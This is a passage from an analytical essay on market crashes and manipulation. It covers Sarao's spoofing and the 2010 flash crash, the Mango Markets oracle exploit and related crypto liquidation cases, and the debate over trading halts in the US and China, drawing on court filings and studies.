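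It is harder to tell whether the pause caused the recovery. Duffy argued that the E-mini stopped falling at once, while shares, which had no such device, continued to fall. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) makes the same comparison with Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture. But single shares have far fewer buyers than the E-mini even in normal trading. SPY is a closer comparison, and it recovered without a Stop Logic of its own, though it may have followed the E-mini up, as it usually does.

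Aldrich and colleagues found that orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange normally changed 7 or 8 milliseconds after the E-mini moved. This pattern lasted until the pause, then disappeared for at least eight minutes. For about three of those minutes, buyers of SPY paid more than the E-mini price, sometimes by five index points or more. The pause may have contributed to this disruption, although the two prices had already diverged a minute before it.

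Aldrich and colleagues found another possible reason for the recovery, which they call preliminary. As the crash began, reports of SPY trades started arriving later and later, so traders were seeing old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports were labelled as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell which prices to trust. The pause may still have contributed, since it may have been needed before the data could be sorted out.

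Stop Logic did not pause trading until the E-mini had lost nearly 5%, because it reacts only to stop-loss orders, and most of the earlier selling came from other types of orders.

### Sarao's sell orders

In June 2009, Sarao asked for help changing a standard trading program. In an email, he asked for a "cancel if close" function, which would withdraw an order if the market price came near it. The finished program placed four to six large sell orders, one price step apart, with the nearest usually at least three steps above the best ask. When the market price moved, the program moved all the orders with it. The exchange displays the ten best prices on each side, so other traders could see the orders, but the orders were very unlikely to trade.

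The CFTC calls this layering. Coscia's large orders had lasted milliseconds, whereas Sarao's could stay for hours. Sarao's orders averaged 504 contracts on the twelve days that the CFTC examined most closely, compared with 7 for other traders' orders, and he cancelled over 99% of his without a trade. While the orders were up, he typically sold contracts and bought them back at a lower price. After cancelling the orders, he bought contracts and then sold them as the price recovered. The CFTC put his profits at about $40 million over several years.

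On 6 May, the program ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. It kept sell orders for 3,000 contracts in the book, and for 3,600 from about 2:13. These made up 20 to 29% of all visible sell orders, and by the end they were almost as large as all visible buy orders combined. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. Between 1:33 and 2:45, Sarao also placed 135 orders by hand, each for 188 or 289 contracts and closer to the best price, and cancelled 132 of them before any part had traded.

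CME staff reviewed trading in the hour around the crash, and Duffy told Congress that they had found no anomalies in the strategies traders were using. Sarao's program had been running for the first 40 minutes of that hour. He used it on at least 442 days, most of them after the crash.

In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC (2016) also announced a settlement in which he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the time he had already spent in custody and a year of home detention.

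### Did the fake orders cause the crash?

The authorities claimed less than many headlines suggested. The criminal complaint, reprinted in part by the legal blog BrokeAndBroker, has a section on how Sarao's manipulation "contributed to" the crash. According to the CFTC's (2016) summary of the court order in the civil case, Sarao contributed to an imbalance between sell and buy orders, which contributed to a sudden shortage of buyers, which, together with other events, contributed to the crash. The guilty plea settles what Sarao did and intended, but not his effect on the crash, because he was in no better position than anyone else to know how thousands of other traders had reacted.

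Testing the claim requires data on both the fake orders and the reactions to them, but each group of researchers had only part of that data.

| Who | Data | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC | Sarao's orders, trades and emails | What other traders would have done without the fake orders |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Every E-mini trade on 3–6 May, by account | Orders that never traded, including nearly all of Sarao's fake ones |
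| Menkveld and Yueshen | Waddell & Reed's own records, and the order book every 25 milliseconds | Changes in the book between those moments |
| Aldrich and colleagues | Every change in the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini book | Whose orders they were |

The study by Kirilenko and colleagues therefore cannot clear Sarao, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. It is also not an independent check on the joint staff report, because all four researchers worked on it as CFTC employees or contractors, and the report relied partly on an early version. Their trade records do show that the longer-term investors' net selling far exceeded what the high-frequency traders and market makers could absorb.

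Waddell & Reed's records make its sale look somewhat less reckless. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's orders were limit orders, which waited for a buyer, and half were market orders, though all were meant to trade. A CFTC press release (2015) described Sarao's layered orders as almost $200 million worth of "persistent downward pressure". The fund was selling about 20 times that amount.

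The timing also makes it harder to blame the crash on Sarao's layering. According to the CFTC, the price typically recovered when he switched the program off. On 6 May he cancelled the layered orders at 2:40, and the steep fall began about a minute later. The layering could have caused that fall only if its effects outlasted the orders, for instance because it had persuaded buyers to leave for the day. Sarao kept placing smaller orders by hand until 2:45, but the complaint gives no count of those placed in the last five minutes.

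Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders like Sarao's move the price. On 34 days in 2010 and 2011, they compared the surplus of sell orders in the E-mini book with the change in price over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts on offer at the fourth to seventh best prices, where Sarao usually placed them, was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The crash was about 500 basis points. When they excluded 6 May, the effect was even smaller and no longer statistically significant. The link may therefore come largely from one day on which Sarao happened to be active and the price fell for other reasons.

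Comparing 0.0135 with 500 is a little unfair, because Sarao's orders stayed in the book for more than two hours. If 3,600 contracts had a proportional effect, repeated every five seconds from 12:17 to 2:40, the falls would add up to about 35 basis points, or 0.35%. The E-mini fell by 3.61% over that period, so even on this generous estimate, Sarao's orders would account for about a tenth of the decline before the crash.

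Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor at Berkeley, supported the CFTC's case in a sworn declaration, which Lofchie describes in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*. Aldrich and colleagues ran a test close to Hendershott's and found a similar-sized effect in the same direction, but could not distinguish it from chance. So the two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether such a small effect could matter.

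Some programs may ignore distant orders until the imbalance becomes extreme and then stop buying altogether. A few such withdrawals on one afternoon would hardly affect an average over 34 days, and Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out this possibility after the event. They found that the distant part of the book was unusually lopsided before the crash. But it had been similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May, when Sarao was also active, and the market did not crash on those days.

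Simulations can show whether a crash like this needs a spoofer. Aldrich and colleagues built a market with two high-frequency traders and a third agent representing everyone else. In their model, a large sale in an unsettled market can produce a flash crash without any news or fake orders. The risk depends on the ratio of fast traders to investors who trade on their estimate of the index's value. This supports the joint staff report's explanation, but the simulated traders follow rules that the researchers chose. The real firms' programs remain secret, so no one can rerun 6 May without Sarao.

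### Starting a cascade and weakening a market

A trader can worsen a crash without starting it. In the cascade formula, *d* / (1 − *g*), selling 75,000 contracts increases the first fall, *d*. Fake orders that scare off some buyers mainly increase the loop gain, *g*, because each later sale then moves the price further.

Suppose the first fall is 1%, and fake orders raise the gain by 0.02.

| Gain without fake orders | Total fall without them | Total fall with them |
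|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.25% | 1.28% |
| 0.80 | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 33% |

Fake orders that do almost no harm in a calm market do a great deal in one that is already close to collapse, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the crash was Sarao's fault. If the market was already amplifying the effects of orders very strongly that afternoon, a small effect like the one Aldrich and colleagues measured could have made a real difference, and so could many other traders' legal orders.

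Aldrich and colleagues conclude that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. His method made him money on many ordinary days, but it would have been a very unreliable way to crash the market on purpose.

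## Forcing automatic liquidations: Mango Markets and later crypto cases

Someone who attacks a cryptocurrency lending platform can often calculate much of the attack's effect in advance. Many of these platforms run on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that carry out an agreement without anyone's approval. The code is usually public, and the ledger shows the loans and the collateral behind them. Sarao had no way to calculate whether his orders would cause a crash, because he could not see the rules that other firms' programs followed.

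### How a lending program seizes collateral

Suppose a borrower deposits 1,000 tokens worth $10 each and borrows $7,000. The program allows a debt of up to 80% of the collateral's value, so the borrower crosses the line when the token's price falls below

7,000 / (0.8 × 1,000) = $8.75.

The program then lets anyone repay the debt and take collateral at a discount, a step called liquidation. Most liquidators also use programs, and they often sell the collateral immediately to secure their profit.

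A smart contract cannot look up prices, so it relies on an oracle, a program that brings in outside data such as the average price on several exchanges. If a few small trades distort that price, a lending program that uses the oracle acts on it anyway. An attacker can push the reported price down to force liquidations, or push it up and borrow against collateral worth very little.

The ledger also helps an attacker estimate the loop gain. Suppose every one-cent fall in the price releases another 10,000 tokens for sale, and selling 10,000 tokens lowers the price by 0.6 cents. The gain is 0.6, and the total fall will be 2.5 times the initial fall. The attacker can get the number of tokens released from public records, but the effect of selling them is less certain because it depends on how many buyers turn up.

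### Eisenberg's trades on Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange where users could also borrow. It offered perpetual futures, which are bets on a token's price with no expiry date. The buyer (the "long") gains when the price rises, and the seller (the "short") gains when it falls. Mango had its own token, MNGO, which cost about four cents and traded in small amounts.

On 11 October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg took almost everything Mango had available to lend. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) and the SEC's *Complaint* (2023) describe the same steps:

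1. Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts on Mango and put $5 million into each.
2. One account sold the other perpetual futures on 488,302,109 MNGO at 3.82 cents, a bet of about $19 million on each side. Only about 500 million of the tokens were in circulation.
3. Over roughly 20 minutes, he bought more than 4.5 million MNGO on outside exchanges, including the three whose prices Mango's oracle averaged.
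4. The price on Mango rose to 54 cents. He borrowed $114 million in other cryptocurrencies against the long account's paper profit, and withdrew it.

Multiplying the size of the bet by the change in price gives the long account's profit at each stage.

| MNGO price | Paper profit of the long account |
|---|---|
| 3.82 cents (start) | 0 |
| 27 cents | $113 million |
| 54 cents (peak) | $245 million |
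| 2 cents (afterwards) | −$9 million |

According to the order records in the SEC's complaint, four purchases on one exchange, costing only about $26,000 in total, raised the price from 4 to 45.5 cents in 67 seconds. The last purchase was of 25 tokens for $11. The prices on the three exchanges reached about 13, 45 and 91 cents, an average of 50. Using the middle price instead of the average would have defeated an attack on a single exchange, but here it would still have given 45 cents.

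The oracle was part of the problem, but Mango's program also accepted the long account's $245 million profit as collateral. That profit was the short account's loss, and the short account had only $5 million to pay it. A cap on position size relative to the tokens in circulation would have stopped Eisenberg at the second step, however bad the price feed was.

Eisenberg knew what the program would do but had to guess how other traders would respond. In a private chat six days earlier, he had mentioned the risk of "hidden liquidity", meaning that others might sell enough MNGO to hold the price down.

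Trading on Mango stopped on or about 12 October, after the money had been taken. Eisenberg then proposed a deal to the holders of MNGO, who governed the platform by vote. He would return about $67 million and keep $47 million as a "bug bounty", a reward for reporting a flaw, and Mango would not pursue a criminal investigation. They accepted, although Mango's published rules limited bounties to $1 million and excluded flaws the finder had already exploited. Mango added $25 million of its own to compensate users.

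Six weeks later, blockchain analysts linked Eisenberg to another attempt, this time to push a token's price down. A wallet borrowed large amounts of the token CRV on the lending platform Aave and sold them, apparently to force the liquidation of a big loan that CRV's founder had secured with the token. Aave's public code made it certain how the program would respond to a fall in price, but the attacker could not be sure how other traders would respond. Buyers stepped in, the price rose, and the attacker's own position was liquidated, leaving Aave with about $1.6 million in unpaid debt.

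### The fraud cases against Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers

The CFTC (2023) called its civil suit its first case of oracle manipulation on a "decentralized exchange". In the criminal case, a jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions, leaving the government to decide whether to retry those charges, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported.

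The judge overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge found too little connection with New York. That part of the ruling did not decide whether the trades were manipulative.

Wire fraud requires a deception, and prosecutors argued that Eisenberg had deceived Mango by pressing a button marked "borrow". Subramanian answered that Mango had no terms of service and that nothing at trial showed that pressing the button created a duty to repay. Eisenberg also had not misstated the value of the collateral, since the platform measured it automatically. The law firm note *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (WilmerHale, 2025) groups this ruling with two others that show how hard it is to prosecute manipulation as an implied false statement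 when the accused only traded.

The government appealed. In a December 2025 brief, described in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, prosecutors pointed out that Mango had told borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They compared Mango's code to the software banks use to approve loans, and noted that people could pause the platform, as they did after the attack. The appeal was still pending in March 2026. By then, Eisenberg was serving four years for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators had found when they arrested him.

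The Norwegian judges who acquitted Larsen and Veiby relied on the fact that the two men had traded openly and on a small scale. Eisenberg could not make either argument. According to the CFTC, he used a false name and identification on one exchange and disguised his location on another. The losses in his case also fell on ordinary depositors, whereas those in the Norwegian case fell mainly on the firm that had chosen to run the flawed program.

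A second American prosecution concerned two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who baited trading programs. Some trading programs scan the transactions waiting to join the Ethereum blockchain for purchases they can profitably jump ahead of. In April 2023 the brothers proposed purchases of rarely traded coins, and three traders' programs bought about $25 million of those coins first, to resell at a higher price. DL News' *Court dispatch* explains that the brothers used an invalid digital signature to make another piece of software reveal the pending transactions. They then replaced their purchases with sales, which left the traders holding coins that hardly anyone wanted.

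The jury in the brothers' trial could not agree on a verdict in November 2025. Prosecutors said that nearly every step served to trick the programs. The defence replied that proposing a transaction is not a promise about what will happen alongside it. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she found no misrepresentation in the transactions and noted that no regulated market's rules prohibited the conduct. She did not decide whether the conduct was right or whether it broke some other law.

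After these two rulings, the owner of a program on an unregulated platform can't count on American fraud law for protection. Written terms of use might help in court, but they would not stop an anonymous attacker abroad.

### The JELLY emergency stop

Hyperliquid, an exchange for perpetual futures, has a vault that pools users' money and trades automatically. In March 2025 the vault also took over positions that the exchange could not liquidate in the ordinary way. This made the vault a buyer or seller of last resort, even when the trade was a bad one.

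On 26 March 2025 a trader opened a short position on almost 400 million units of JELLY, a small token worth about one cent, and opened long positions from other accounts. The trader then withdrew collateral from the short account, which forced its liquidation, and the vault inherited the short. Heavy buying on other exchanges pushed up the price of JELLY. Each one-cent rise added about $4 million to the vault's paper loss, which reached roughly $12 million.

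Hyperliquid's validators, who run the computers that maintain its blockchain, voted to remove JELLY from the exchange. They settled every open contract at $0.0095, close to the price at which the trader had opened the short and far below the market price. The vault ended with a profit of about $700,000. The blockchain analysis firm Arkham estimated that the trader had withdrawn most of the deposited money before Hyperliquid restricted the accounts, but was still down almost $1 million.

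The vote worked as an emergency stop, but it went much further than a trading halt, after which buyers and sellers normally find a new price themselves. Here a small group picked the price, and their choice turned their own platform's loss into a gain. Gracy Chen, who had a competitor's reasons to complain as head of the rival exchange Bitget, called the response unprofessional and compared Hyperliquid to FTX, the exchange that collapsed in 2022. The objection is fair, because a trader who had honestly bet on JELLY would have lost a legitimate profit if Hyperliquid's foundation had not later promised to compensate users, except for flagged accounts.

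Letting the contracts run would have exposed the vault's depositors to a loss with no clear limit. Hyperliquid could have avoided that choice with a rule set in advance, and it soon announced several. It limited how much of the vault's money could back liquidations and capped the total positions in each token based on the token's market value. A similar attack still followed in November 2025, when someone built up long positions in another small token, POPCAT, while a large buy order supported the price. The order then disappeared, the price collapsed, and the vault lost about $4.9 million on the positions it inherited. The attacker lost about $3 million in deposits, so they either meant only to do damage or made a profit on another exchange.

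### The liquidations of 10–11 October 2025

On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from around $122,000 earlier that day to below $105,000, and many smaller tokens lost more than half their value within minutes. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in positions liquidated over 24 hours, the largest total on record at the time. The positions belonged to about 1.6 million traders. The total measures the size of the positions, not their owners' losses, and it may be too low because some exchanges publish only a sample of their liquidations.

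Price feeds made things worse on Binance, the largest exchange. Traders there could use USDe, a token meant to stay at one dollar, as collateral. Binance valued it by the price in its own order book, which fell to about 65 cents while the price on the main outside markets stayed close to a dollar. A trader with 1,000 USDe behind a position that needed $700 of collateral then had only $650, and Binance's program liquidated the position even if the bet itself had lost no money. Two other tokens had the same problem. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation.

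Several exchanges also ran out of willing buyers for the liquidated positions and turned to automatic deleveraging. In this process, the exchange closes some winning traders' positions at a set price, so that the losing side no longer owes more than it can pay. Eisenberg had compared his settlement with Mango to this, although he had been on both sides of the bet and kept $47 million. Deleveraging can slow a cascade, since the exchange no longer has to sell the losing positions into an empty order book. But many of the winners had held short positions as insurance against a fall in other tokens they owned. Once the exchange closed those positions, these traders had good reason to sell the tokens.

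Some traders suspected an attack. Binance had announced on 6 October that it would change how it valued the three tokens starting on 14 October, so anyone who wanted to exploit the old method had to act before then. An account on Hyperliquid had also built up large short positions before the tariff announcement and made well over $100 million.

The order of events makes it less likely that an attack on the three tokens caused the crash. Binance says the wider market reached its low at about 21:20 UTC, and the severe fall in the three tokens came after 21:36. Binance had an interest in this version, but outsiders can easily check timestamped prices. The short positions could reflect luck or advance knowledge of the tariff news, neither of which would involve misleading a program. Somebody may have pushed USDe down once the market was already in trouble, but the tariff news and the amount of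 borrowed money are enough to explain the crash as a whole.

### Slower prices, caps and missing halts

A platform can make its price feed harder to manipulate by averaging prices over time. If Mango had used a 30-minute average and Eisenberg had kept the price at 54 cents for 20 of those minutes, the average would have been 37 cents and the long account would still have shown a profit of $164 million. With a one-hour average, the same 20 minutes would have produced an average of 21 cents and a profit of $82 million. A longer average forces an attacker to hold the price up for longer, which costs more, but it also delays liquidations in a genuine crash, when lenders need them quickly.

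Mango's next version avoided part of this problem by keeping a second, slow-moving price. For new loans, it valued collateral at the lower of the slow price and the current one, so a sudden jump in price didn't let a borrower take out more. Aave and other lenders cap how much of each token they accept as collateral or lend out, which limits the loss even if the oracle fails completely.

Aave valued USDe at the price of another dollar token, so the fall in USDe's price on Binance did not trigger liquidations on Aave. But if USDe had really failed, Aave would have kept lending against it at nearly full value. After the crash, Binance compromised by adding the price at which holders can redeem such tokens to its calculation.

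None of these measures stops a cascade that begins with real news. A sharp fall on a stock exchange would have led to a trading halt, but the crypto exchanges had no common rule for one. Halting a single exchange might have sent sellers to the others, as happened when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in May 2010. A halt is also riskier for a lending program than for a stock exchange, because the collateral can keep losing value elsewhere while liquidations are suspended. If the halt also blocks deposits, borrowers cannot add collateral to save their positions.

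## Trading halts: China 2016, and the United States in 2015 and 2020

American stock exchanges have had a common rule for halting all stock trading since 1988, and they later added a second rule for individual stocks. China introduced a market-wide rule in January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days. Economists disagree about whether such rules calm a falling market or speed its fall. Their effect seems to depend a good deal on how long a halt lasts and how close the next one is.

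### The market-wide thresholds

The American rule compares the S&P 500 index with its close on the previous trading day.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. They stop trading in all shares and share options, including those of companies outside the index.

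The rule goes back to 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6%. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady found that trading had broken down in places, and preferred planning halts in advance to relying on "chaos and system failure". The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), by representatives of exchanges and trading firms, describes the first version of the rule. It halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, which were then falls of 12% and 19%.

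As share prices rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage of the Dow. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but on 27 October 1997, when the Dow first crossed them, 350 points was only 4.54%. Trading stopped for half an hour at 2:36 p.m. After it resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second halt closed the market for the day. SEC staff found little evidence of the kind of buyer shortage that would have justified a halt. Many in the industry thought the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have encouraged selling.

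In 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30%, which did not halt trading during the crash of May 2010. They adopted the present thresholds in 2012. Between 1962 and early 2021, the S&P 500 fell 7% or more during the day only 16 times.

### A moving band for single shares

Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which the SEC first approved in 2012, keeps each share's trades inside a moving price band. For a large company's share at $25, it works like this:

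1. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, here $25. The band extends 5% either way, from $23.75 to $26.25.
2. Suppose sellers use up every offer to buy above $23.75, and the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75. The share enters a "limit state", and nobody can trade below that price.
3. If buyers take the offer within 15 seconds, or the seller cancels it, normal trading continues.
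4. Otherwise trading pauses for five minutes and resumes with an auction.

The band is 10% for most smaller companies and wider for shares priced at $3 or less. For large companies, it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, so about 89% of limit states ended without a pause. Pauses rose from 8,787 in 2024. About 65% of the 2025 pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more, which made up 41% of all securities. The daytime rules did not change in substance during the year.

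### What a halt does to buyers and sellers

Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, who had both worked for Brady's task force, made the theoretical case for halts in 1991. In a crash, the last reported price may be out of date, so an investor willing to buy at $95 cannot tell whether a market order will trade at $90 or $99, and may wait. During a halt, buyers can find out how many shares are for sale and place orders at stated prices. If enough of them do, trading resumes with more buy orders waiting, and each later sale moves the price less, which lowers the loop gain. The five-second pause of May 2010 may have worked this way.

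Avanidhar Subrahmanyam pointed out in 1994 that traders also react before a halt. Someone who must sell today and fears trading will halt may sell immediately at a worse price. Such sales can push the price to the threshold that triggers a halt when it would not otherwise have reached it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The effect should be stronger for longer halts. Suppose a fund would lose 1% to price impact by selling immediately, and 5% if a halt kept it from selling until tomorrow. It does better to sell immediately if the chance of a halt exceeds 20%. If the halt lasts only 15 minutes and waiting through it costs 0.5%, the fund should wait even when the halt is certain.

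A small change in behaviour can trigger a halt. With a loop gain of 0.5, a first fall of 3% grows to 6%, short of the 7% threshold for a halt. If nervous selling raises the gain to 0.6, the total fall becomes 7.5% and trading halts.

Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, but in their model the cause is debt. Optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy shares. While the market is open, they can sell a little after each fall and so avoid owing more than they own. During a halt they can't sell, and the shares may lose a lot of value before trading resumes. They therefore pay off their debts as the price nears the threshold, which leaves the pessimists to set the price. Volatility rises sharply and a halt becomes more likely. In the model, halts can still leave investors better off overall if much of the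 trading they prevent would have been misguided speculation.

### China's four days

China's rule took effect on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. It was based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move in either direction halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later.

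| Event | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading halts | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:59 a.m. |

The market opens at 9:30, so investors could trade for only about 14 minutes on 7 January. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule. The commission said the rule was not the main cause of the falls but had a certain magnet effect.

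The pace of the falls fits that view. On 4 January the index fell 5% in a little over two hours of trading, then another two percentage points in about six minutes, roughly nine times as fast. On 7 January it fell more than twice as fast after the halt as before it. Once trading resumed, everyone knew that a further fall of two points would lock them in until the next day. By the calculation above, selling early makes the most sense at that point.

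However, investors had other reasons to sell. Manufacturing figures were weak, the yuan was losing value, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The market also kept falling without the rule. The CSI 300 lost about 5% on 11 January and 6% on 26 January. Because neither fall reached 7%, fear of the second threshold may have caused some of the selling on the earlier days, but two falls are too few to show this.

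The Chinese rule had much the same flaw as the American rule of 1997. In both, the first halt came after a fall of about 5%, and a further fall of two or three percentage points closed the market. The present American thresholds are six or seven percentage points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

### Fund prices on 24 August 2015

A halt in some securities can also distort the prices of others. On the morning of 24 August 2015, the S&P 500 fell 5.3% in the first five minutes, according to figures reposted by Hedge Fund Alpha. The fall was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds.

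A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns. Suppose the holdings are worth $50 for each fund share and the fund's price drops to $42. A trader would usually buy the fund and sell the holdings for a profit of $8, which would help close the gap. But that morning, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards delayed the start of trading there in nearly half of the shares that such funds owned. If half of the $50 was in shares that had not opened, that half might still be worth $25, or it might be worth $17, which would bring the holdings down to $42 and leave no profit. Traders who could not tell had good reason not to make the trade. SEC chair Mary Jo White told an advisory committee that some funds traded far below the value of their holdings (Markets Media, *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*).

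The pauses then hindered the recovery. One fund, which holds the less volatile shares in the S&P 500, went through five pauses in the first half hour and traded for less than two minutes in between. The bands limit rises as well as falls. A fund 20% below its proper value has to rise 25% to recover, which takes about five steps of 5%.

Unopened shares cannot be the whole explanation. All Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time, but a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was extremely volatile. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses happened because trading volume jumped while buyers and sellers withdrew from the order books. Funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, perhaps because investors used them to get out of the whole market quickly.

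The exchanges later changed how they set the first price band of the day and made reopenings after a pause more uniform, according to the fund company Global X. The publisher of the S&P 500 also changed how it calculates the index. It had taken each share's price from the share's home exchange, so a share that had not opened there still counted at its old price. It now uses prices from all exchanges. The change matters for the market-wide rule because an index with many old prices can understate a crash.

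### The four halts of March 2020

The S&P 500 crossed the 7% threshold four times in ten days as the coronavirus spread.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Before the first three halts, most of the fall had already happened overnight. E-mini futures had reached their 5% overnight limit each time. On those mornings, SPY's price range before the market opened was 8 to 10%, compared with 0.66% on an average January morning. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most of the index's stocks had traded on their home exchanges.

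The fall on 18 March began at about 10:45 a.m. and was slower. In the last few minutes before the halt, the number of shares offered and sought at the best prices was close to its January level for most types of security. Greenwald and Stein's argument for a halt is weaker here, since buyers had not obviously disappeared.

The halts went smoothly, and all of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading in time. After each halt, every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the scheduled reopening. The MWCB Working Group also found that second-by-second price changes soon settled to the level of other days that spring. After the halts on the first three days, more individual shares hit the upper limit of their price bands than the lower.

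The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. But it noted that the first 15 minutes of trading are often the most volatile of the day, and three of the four halts began in those minutes. Some of the calm would probably have come without the halts. The index also fell further after every halt.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* partly addresses this problem by comparing the change around each halt with the change in a comparison group. It found that volatility, spreads and trading volume rose immediately after trading resumed, and that the halts supported purchases, especially of the shares that had fallen hardest. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that selling pressure eased and returns stabilised after the halts, but Investment Executive reports that the study also found wider spreads.

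Buyers came back, as Greenwald and Stein would expect, but market makers widened their spreads, so trading cost more. Some of the more favourable assessments come from exchanges and firms that help run the system, although the finding about wider spreads counts against their own case.

### Tests of the magnet effect

In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC suggested raising the first American threshold from 7% to 10%, citing evidence from China that selling had intensified as the market neared 7%. The MWCB Working Group rejected the proposal after March 2020, and the one member who had also sat on the subcommittee agreed. The group saw no evidence of such a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It argued that the index had kept falling after the halts, so the level where it settled had little to do with the 7% threshold.

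This argument is weak because the magnet effect concerns how fast the price falls before it reaches a threshold. A further fall after the halt does not show whether fear of the halt sped up the earlier selling. Three of the halts came too soon after the opening to study how the price approached the threshold.

Better evidence against a magnet effect comes from 11 March, when the index fell as much as 6.07% and then turned around. The low of 12.18% on 16 March does not show that the 13% threshold had no magnet effect, because the index started its late slide about 35 minutes before the close, just as the 13% halt ceased to apply for the day. The group lacked the data to draw a conclusion about the 20% threshold, where a magnet effect is most plausible because a halt would close the market until the next day.

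Research on other markets is divided. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews earlier tests and finds no consensus. One study of US Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to reverse near the limit, and another study found a magnet effect in Korean shares. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) finds evidence of a calming effect in China, but cites work on the Tehran exchange that found a magnet effect, to which institutional investors contributed more than others. Chen and colleagues found support for their model's predictions in American market data.

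Some of this disagreement may come from comparing different rules. Many of these studies concern price limits, which block trades beyond a certain price but often let trading continue within it. A holder willing to accept the limit price may still find a buyer, and so has less reason to rush than before a full halt. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated both and found them about equally good at preventing falls when they used the same price range and time range. It found an advantage for circuit breakers only when a mistaken order had caused the fall and the rule applied to single shares. It also warned that a halt based on an index can set off a rush to sell as the index nears the threshold.

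Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret. Sornette's *Critical Market Crashes* (2003) notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and also some of the largest losses. Countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison shows at most that strict circuit breakers do not prevent a crash.

### Overnight trading from December 2026

Several American exchanges, including Nasdaq and a platform of the New York Stock Exchange, scheduled overnight trading to begin at 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that the exchanges will close for only one hour on weekdays. Overnight trading through brokerages and banks made up 0.8% of volume in the second quarter of 2026, so overnight order books are likely to be thin.

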